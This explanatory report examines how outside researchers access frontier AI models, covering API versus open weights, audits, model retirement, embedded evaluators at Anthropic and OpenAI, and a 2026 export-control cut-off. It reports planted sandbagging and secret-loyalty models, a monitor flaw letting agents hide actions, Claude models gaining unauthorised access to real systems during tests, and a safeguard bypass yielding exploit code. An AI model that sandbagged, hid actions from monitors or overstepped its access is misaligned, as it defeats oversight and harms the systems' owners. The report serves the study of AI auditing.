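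Defenders also didn't know how long they had. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced 24 days later that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3's weights were public less than three months after the prediction. A software company that relied on the forecast and planned to finish its repairs in December would have been about three months late.

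## Which research cannot be done through an API?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted programmes give approved users a model that refuses less often, but not its weights. A security team searching its own software for flaws rarely needs the weights, but people who study the model itself often do. A researcher using an API can count how often a model lies, but can't check whether its internal computations differ when it does.

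Researchers have black-box access when they can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access when they can also inspect and change the weights and internal computations. Anything in between is grey-box access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into five kinds by what a researcher can do with it.

| Kind of access | A question it can answer | Ordinary API | Open weights |
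|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How often does the model refuse? | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | How little training removes the refusals? | Sometimes, on examples the provider accepts | Yes |
| Inspecting internals | Do lies and honest answers look different inside the model? | No | Yes |
| Modifying internals | Which part of the model produces a refusal? | No | Yes |
| Background information | Did the training data contain the test questions? | Rarely | Rarely |

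Some APIs offer slightly more than sampling by also returning the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token of the answer. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many API providers, an endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 164 of OpenRouter's 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned these probabilities.

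Fine-tuning through an API is useful for many experiments, but a researcher testing how easily training could make a model help with weapons would have to submit training examples that the provider is likely to reject.

Evaluators may also need a version of the model without safeguards, because when a safeguard makes the model refuse a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. SaferAI had this problem with Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI avoided it because it could test closed models with their system-level safeguards off. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to an API.

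### What researchers lacked in 2023

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 to find out how access affects research. In 32, the researchers studied models that they or their organisation had built. Another 22 used open models, six used only an API, and six combined several kinds of access. Five of the six API-only papers evaluated what models could do or how safely they behaved. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside) used only an API.

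The search started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, so its results probably overstate how much safety research uses internal models. Only one of the 18 papers by academics used internal models, while ten used open models.

Published papers also can't show which projects researchers gave up, so Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all mainly at universities, said that access often decided whether they could carry out a project. One needed to fine-tune a model to study how its behaviour would change, but couldn't use the largest open models because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

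Eight interviewees complained that APIs came with too little information about the models. In one published study, the author explained a model's behaviour by assuming the developer had trained it on human feedback. The author later learned that the developer hadn't, so the explanation no longer applied.

Some complaints about API-only access are out of date. One interviewee wanted to study how models use letters such as x and y to stand for words, which GPT-4 did easily and the open models of the time did badly. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, so researchers seldom have to wait long for an open model with a given ability. Researchers still have too little information about how models are trained, whether the models are released through an API or as open weights.

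### What black-box tests can establish

Much of what outsiders know about closed models, including most comparisons of their hacking ability with that of open models, comes from black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. The same tests work on any model, whatever its internal design, and can also cover the filters a provider runs around it.

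For some questions, access to a model's internals adds little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, some of which treated two groups of people very differently, and tested how accurately an auditor could estimate the difference. More queries reduced the auditor's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor also had enough computing power to analyse them. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the auditor can already see the outputs, and the unfairness they measured is a difference between two averages of those outputs.

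### The argument for white-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that black-box tests, in which auditors only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, miss too much. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the inputs a language model accepts, so they will probably never see a failure that needs an unusual trigger. Their tests can therefore prove that a failure exists but not that the model has none. The tests also can't show whether a behavior comes from the model or from its filters, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

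White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for problems. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use these instead of guesswork to find inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training suppressed. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data and internal documents too, since these can reveal where a problem came from.

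One example is a model that may adapt its answers to please users of different political views. A black-box auditor can collect conversations and look for signs of this, while a white-box auditor can also check whether the user's politics are detectable in the model's internal computations. If they aren't, that is much stronger evidence against such adaptation than finding no signs of it in conversations.

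Researchers have since tested parts of this argument by planting hidden behaviours in open-weight models and then trying to find them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, including through violence. The models otherwise behaved normally.

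Five black-box methods with hand-written prompts detected nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best method detected the behaviour in 17% of attempts. Using another language model to check a sample of the training data did find harmful examples, even when they made up only about 3% of the data. These results support giving auditors the training data, but they are weaker evidence about white-box tools, which the experiment did not test.

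In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested some of these tools. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform on purpose, but could have distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming. It could question the models and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three. The probes gave better evidence than the models' answers, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

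The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the other models, so it was a poor way to tell which ones were underperforming. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is mainly needs to see its full ability, and fine-tuning was the best way to reveal it.

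*AuditBench*, however, seems to show that hidden behaviours can be found without access to a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with such behaviours, including flattering users and opposing AI regulation, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well, and one that tried to make the models more honest by altering their internal activity reduced success to 22.3%.

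But the best black-box tools need features that many APIs don't offer. The top one made the model continue raw text outside the normal chat format, and another wrote the beginning of the model's answer. A provider can disable both. A researcher limited to ordinary chat is closer to the agent that succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. That researcher could still have a second model write many varied prompts, which the tools needed in order to help.

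The white-box results may also depend as much on the agent as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use a tool that had produced the right evidence. A human team might have done better. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not.

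Goyal and colleagues also measured how much internal access helps to detect lies by four open-weight language models. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors without access to a model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 conversations. Detectors with access to a single layer scored 0.92 after 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Access to more layers barely raised the average. Even full access did not produce a dependable lie detector. When the researchers tested the detectors with full access and the most training data on new kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

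Casper and colleagues seem right that black-box tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour, and that fine-tuning and training data reveal things these tests miss. Their case is weaker for interpretability, because current tools often raise false alarms or stop working on unfamiliar examples. These failures are still a reason to give researchers white-box access, because researchers can't improve the tools without testing them on models.

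### Models that change or disappear

Science depends on other people being able to repeat an experiment, which is difficult when a company can replace the model being studied. Part of the problem is that a name such as "gpt-4o" is a moving alias, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time (*LLM Code Smells*, 2026). A longer name with a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", refers to one version. A researcher who uses the alias in January and again in June may test two different models without knowing it.

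Two versions of the same model can perform very differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Half the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost all of them composite, so it scored about 50%. It had also stopped working through the problem in steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics in general, but it shows that a conclusion about the model from March could be wrong by June. Chen and colleagues could make the comparison only because OpenAI still offered both dated versions.

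The system behind a dated model name can still change. A provider may store the weights less precisely to save money, install new software or alter the hidden instructions that accompany each request. To look for such changes, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the answer. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggested that something had changed.

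The study found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hosted open-weight models accounted for 34. The hosting companies contacted did not confirm any changes, so some of the 37 may be false alarms, although one said it made changes regularly. Researchers who pay someone else to run an open-weight model therefore can't assume it stays the same. They can avoid the problem by running the weights themselves and recording the software and settings.

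Providers may not notice a change either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also introduces a test that doesn't need token probabilities. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can upset that balance. The test can alert researchers to a change but can't restore the earlier version.

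Once a provider retires an API-only model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* ("List of AI model retirement and shutdown dates"). Two months is less time than many journals take to review a paper. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 11 December as the date OpenAI removes GPT-5 and o3 from its API. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from 1 December. This keeps customers' software running, but a researcher who misses the announcement could publish results under the wrong model's name.

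Researchers can also lose models they have modified. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the shutdown included versions customers had fine-tuned. A researcher who had fine-tuned one for an experiment would have no copy of it.

Companies retire models when few customers use them, even if researchers still have reason to study them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused trouble in 2025, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but some had become attached to it. OpenAI kept it in the API for the time being, and TecAdmin lists January 2027 as the retirement date for the last versions. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to run new tests on the model to study that attachment.

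Studies of published research suggest that many results can no longer be checked. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 69 software engineering studies that used commercial models. Only five were suitable for a reproduction attempt, and of those, two could be partly reproduced and three could not be reproduced at all. Retired models affected at least four studies, but missing instructions and broken code, which are the researchers' responsibility, also caused problems.

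*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) includes an audit of its own tests, which ran between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available from the service used to test them. One was Gemma 3 12B, whose weights Google has published. A reviewer could still download Gemma, though not in the exact form the service had offered, but could not download a closed model at all.

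In medicine, unrepeatable results could affect decisions about patients. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 77.7% of the language model citations in the papers it examined were to commercial APIs. It recommends using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat years later, such as support for clinical guidelines, and archiving the weights with the paper. That seems sensible when an open model does the task well enough, but it can't help researchers who study a particular closed model.

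### Terms of service, cost and confidentiality

A researcher who uses an API needs the continuing permission of the company under study. Terms of service can forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but testing the safeguards requires such attempts. An automated monitoring system may not distinguish someone checking whether a model will help make a weapon from someone who wants the weapon. The provider can close the account in the middle of the study, and researchers who can't risk this may choose a safer subject. Terms against distillation can cause similar doubts for researchers who train a small model on a larger one's answers to see which behaviours it picks up.

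A small change to an API can also hinder research, even if the provider bans no one. According to Chauvin and colleagues, on 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The monitoring method relied on requesting a single token to keep costs down, so the change made the study harder. OpenAI may have had an unrelated reason for it.

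Cost limits how thoroughly outsiders can test a model. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 ordinary conversations, a researcher needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.95). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a thousand-token question and a thousand-token answer cost 1.8 cents, so 3,000 such conversations would cost $54. If the failure happens once in a million conversations, the same test would cost about $54,000. A failure that rare could still happen several times a day in a model with millions of users.

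Tests of longer tasks cost more per attempt. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier study of how models correct their own code. Two of its research questions alone required more than 3,000 requests, because each of 394 tasks had to run with four types of feedback on two models. The experiments also had to finish before one of the models was retired. In 2023, OpenAI had a programme to subsidise researchers' use of its models, but a doctoral student Bucknall and Trager interviewed still found statistically sound experiments expensive without free credits.

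Even with open weights, few university laboratories own the hardware needed to run the largest models. A laboratory that rents the hardware can at least repeat an experiment without asking the developer's permission.

The company under study can also read the researcher's queries unless it has agreed not to keep them. It could learn about a damaging result before publication and correct the model's answers to those particular prompts, as Casper and colleagues feared. It might do this in good faith, to fix a reported problem, but readers who tried the published prompts would then get better answers even if the general weakness remained. The company could also train on the test questions, which would make them useless for measuring later models. With downloaded weights, researchers can keep their questions private until they publish.

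### What open weights leave out

A model's weights don't reveal how the developer trained it. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he argues that without the training data and code, outsiders can't study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups. They can measure biases in the finished model but have to guess where these came from.

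Even a fully open model is not enough for some experiments. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, required training several models from scratch on different data. This was affordable for models with 6.9 billion weights, but hardly any university could afford to repeat it at the size of Kimi K3.

Findings from open models may also fail to carry over to stronger closed ones. *AuditBench* relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, and Taylor and colleagues used the same model for their underperforming versions. Both groups planted the behaviours through fine-tuning. A similar behaviour that a newer model developed during its original training might be easier or harder to find than a planted one, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment.

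Results can differ even among open models of similar age. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, full internal access improved lie detection by 0.21 on Mistral's model but only 0.08 on Google's Gemma. The first internal layer gave nearly all the benefit on Llama and Qwen, while deeper layers kept helping on Mistral's model. A single rule about how much access auditors need may therefore not suit every model.

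Casper and colleagues point out that researchers used white-box methods on open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An API was then enough to check that the attacks also worked on the closed models. This approach suits problems that many models share. It is much less useful for a flaw that comes from one company's own training, because outsiders have no open copy in which to look for the cause. To study such a flaw, researchers need deeper access from the developer, through a special research API or by working inside the company.

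## Can outside researchers get deeper access without public release?

A developer can give selected outside researchers more access than its ordinary API provides while keeping the weights private. Such arrangements range from giving researchers free credits to letting them work inside the company. Deeper access lets researchers answer harder questions, but companies grant it to far fewer people and usually want some say over what they publish.

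### Credits and protection from bans

A researcher with free API credits has the same access as a paying customer, so the company reveals no extra secrets and has little reason to demand control over the results. A $1,000 grant would have paid for about 55,000 short conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, enough to find fairly rare failures. But the company chooses who gets the credits, and places can be scarce, as they were in OpenAI's academic programme for GPT-3.

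A researcher with credits can still lose access if the company closes their account because the tests look like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Since a criminal could also claim to be doing research, a company could let universities or another independent body approve researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a ban.

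Under this proposal the company doesn't have to choose the researchers, and it could delay publication to fix a flaw but couldn't prevent publication. The main risk is that a working method for bypassing the safeguards could leak, which is more dangerous with a model that can build exploits than it was with the chatbots of 2024. A safe harbour wouldn't give researchers any new information about the model, and refusals would still interrupt their tests.

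### A research API

Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023 that developers build a separate API for trusted researchers. It would identify the exact model in use, give information about its size and training data, and return the probabilities behind each answer. Researchers could fine-tune the model, and old versions would stay available after new ones came out. Researchers could also use "model families", groups of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, to study the effect of that difference.

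Such an API would make studies of closed models much easier to repeat. It would help interpretability research less, because the proposed core features don't include inspecting or changing a model's internal computations. Bucknall and Trager expected that kind of access to matter more if interpretability methods became reliable.

Richer outputs would also help competitors, because a full list of probabilities is more useful for training an imitation of the model than a single chosen word. Bucknall and Trager therefore wanted strong security, and would offer the extra features at least to trusted researchers with relevant projects. The developer would presumably decide who qualified.

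Misuse is a weak reason to refuse such access to an old model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than a year old when Anthropic retired it in November 2026, and by then anyone could download a stronger model. Keeping it available to a few hundred researchers would have used some of Anthropic's hardware but helped criminals very little.

### Experiments on weights that stay on the server

Researchers can study a model's internals without a copy of the weights. Under Shevlane's proposal, they would send their analysis software to the developer, which would choose whose software to run and could withhold any result.

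Limiting the volume of results a developer returns to researchers protects a closed model's weights much better than it protects the design. Suppose the model takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Kimi K3 does, and each researcher may take away one megabyte of results a day. A researcher would need more than 4,000 years to copy the weights. But a few lines of text could reveal how many layers the model has or how they connect, which a competitor might find valuable.

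In *Releasing the Source Code of Language Models via Conversational Access*, Hunter proposes a more indirect method, in which users would ask a model to modify itself and never touch its internals. Hunter admits that users might not be able to tell what had changed. For example, a model told to read law reports and become an accurate judge might start using race to predict verdicts. This makes conversational access a poor tool for research, though Hunter suggests combining it with Shevlane's method.

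### Testing before release

Some outsiders can test a model before its public release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they covered subjects including deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR and two other private groups among its testers. Outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final candidates. OpenAI said it reports testers' findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant", so it largely decides which findings to include.

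A government chooses the staff of its own institute, so a developer can't fill it with friendly examiners. But the institute still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, or a closed model with its safeguards turned off.

Models without safeguards can do damage during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them real internet access. AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Companies that give outsiders such models therefore have to worry about what the models might do, as well as about stolen secrets.

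METR also studied the companies themselves for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the notes a model writes while working towards an answer). They also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose in the public report.

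### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover.

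Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so Anthropic still controls publication in a field where careless details could be especially dangerous. Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

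Six people with this much access could leak a great deal. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

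### What METR could and couldn't judge

METR's October review of the same risk report relied on more limited access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

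METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developer did not intend was low. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

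Reading one confidential document changed METR's opinion of the monitoring, but it didn't establish whether the models had dangerous aims. Readers of the public report couldn't see the examples that changed METR's mind.

METR had deeper access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which it published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. The review covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

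*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it showed METR. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it made the speedup sound further from two than the private figures did.

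METR's reasoning is only partly public. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR could disclose that important redactions existed, so readers at least know where they have to take its word, but they still can't check the argument.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also reveal problems before the outsiders read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four break-ins described above, but that search missed a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth. Anthropic discovered the fourth in August while collecting transcripts to send to METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

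### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried a short version of this arrangement before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they saw internal code and documents, talked to some technical staff, and used company devices that stayed on the premises. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so.

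OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication.

| Assessor | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
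| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; a wider study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks of access starting in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. Transluce says this access is not "employee-like", and OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce takes no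 payment from OpenAI and plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

The main complaint about the programme is that assessors' access is too limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this access with Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

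OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a pilot, but the four subjects leave a large gap. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Amodei's promise in September put that check first among the evaluators' duties.

### A few examiners or many researchers

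Even a generous version of these programmes admits very few people.

| Route | People admitted |
|---|---|
| Open weights | No limit; gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month |
| Academic access to GPT-3 | A very small share of tens of thousands of applicants |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 2 |

Most downloads have nothing to do with safety research, and one person can account for many of them. Still, a small team can't examine everything it has access to. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than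 human researchers'.

Deeper access can make up for having fewer evaluators, to some extent. Suppose an outsider with downloaded weights has a 1% chance of noticing a certain flaw, while an evaluator inside the company has a 30% chance. Six evaluators would then have an 88% chance of finding it, about the same as 210 outsiders. But this assumes they search independently, and six colleagues who share an office and a method are likely to overlook the same things. An open community also includes people no company would think to invite.

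Independence is a further problem. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors can investigate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case against Anthropic's arrangement with METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

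METR's reviews suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does. In one review it called part of the company's case far from adequate, and in the other it thought the models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't. However, an evaluator that needs a company's permission for future reviews has a reason to be gentle, and outsiders can't see any criticisms it decided not to make.

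METR saw information that publishing the weights would not have given the public. Anyone who downloads a model can study its behaviour and internals, but not how well the developer monitors its agents or how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Some of the models involved may also be too dangerous to publish. If a few outside examiners don't get access to such a model, often no outsider realistically will.

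This defence works best for models that nobody outside the company can use, but Transluce can't publish results on those models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but other researchers won't be able to check them.

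## Who gains and loses power when the strongest models are available only through an API?

METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it, and customers of a closed model depend on its developer in a similar way. Critics of this dependence argue that API-only release concentrates economic power, gives companies control over what people may ask and what models may answer, lets a government cut off foreign users, and exposes users' data to the provider. These problems can occur separately. If twenty companies sold equally good models through APIs, none would dominate the market, but each could still read its customers' requests.

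### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

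Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. If that is right, the order took almost nothing away from attackers. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

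On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day, 19 days after losing it. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access. Businesses whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model risked an interruption even if all their staff were American.

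Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Some businesses turned to open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026). Japan suggested it might use OpenAI's models for cyber defence instead. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the Monday after the order, and its shares rose by more than 30% that day. The company advertised the model as one that nobody could withdraw. It is unclear how many customers switched permanently. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on the API gateway OpenRouter before the order, according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026).

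The US government gained influence over Anthropic from the dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on future model releases and to report malicious activity, in a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that governments may need to block a model in extraordinary cases but warned against "impulse and political favoritism", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic was already suing the administration over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which made suspicion of favouritism hard to avoid but does not prove the order was retaliation.

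### Weights without computers

*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, calls what happened a "kill switch" and lists earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions.

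No government can switch off a model that a hospital in Lyon has downloaded and runs on its own machines. But the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Nolan. A European company that runs a Chinese model on servers rented from an American cloud provider depends on both countries. The US government has also begun to restrict remote use of chips. In November it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

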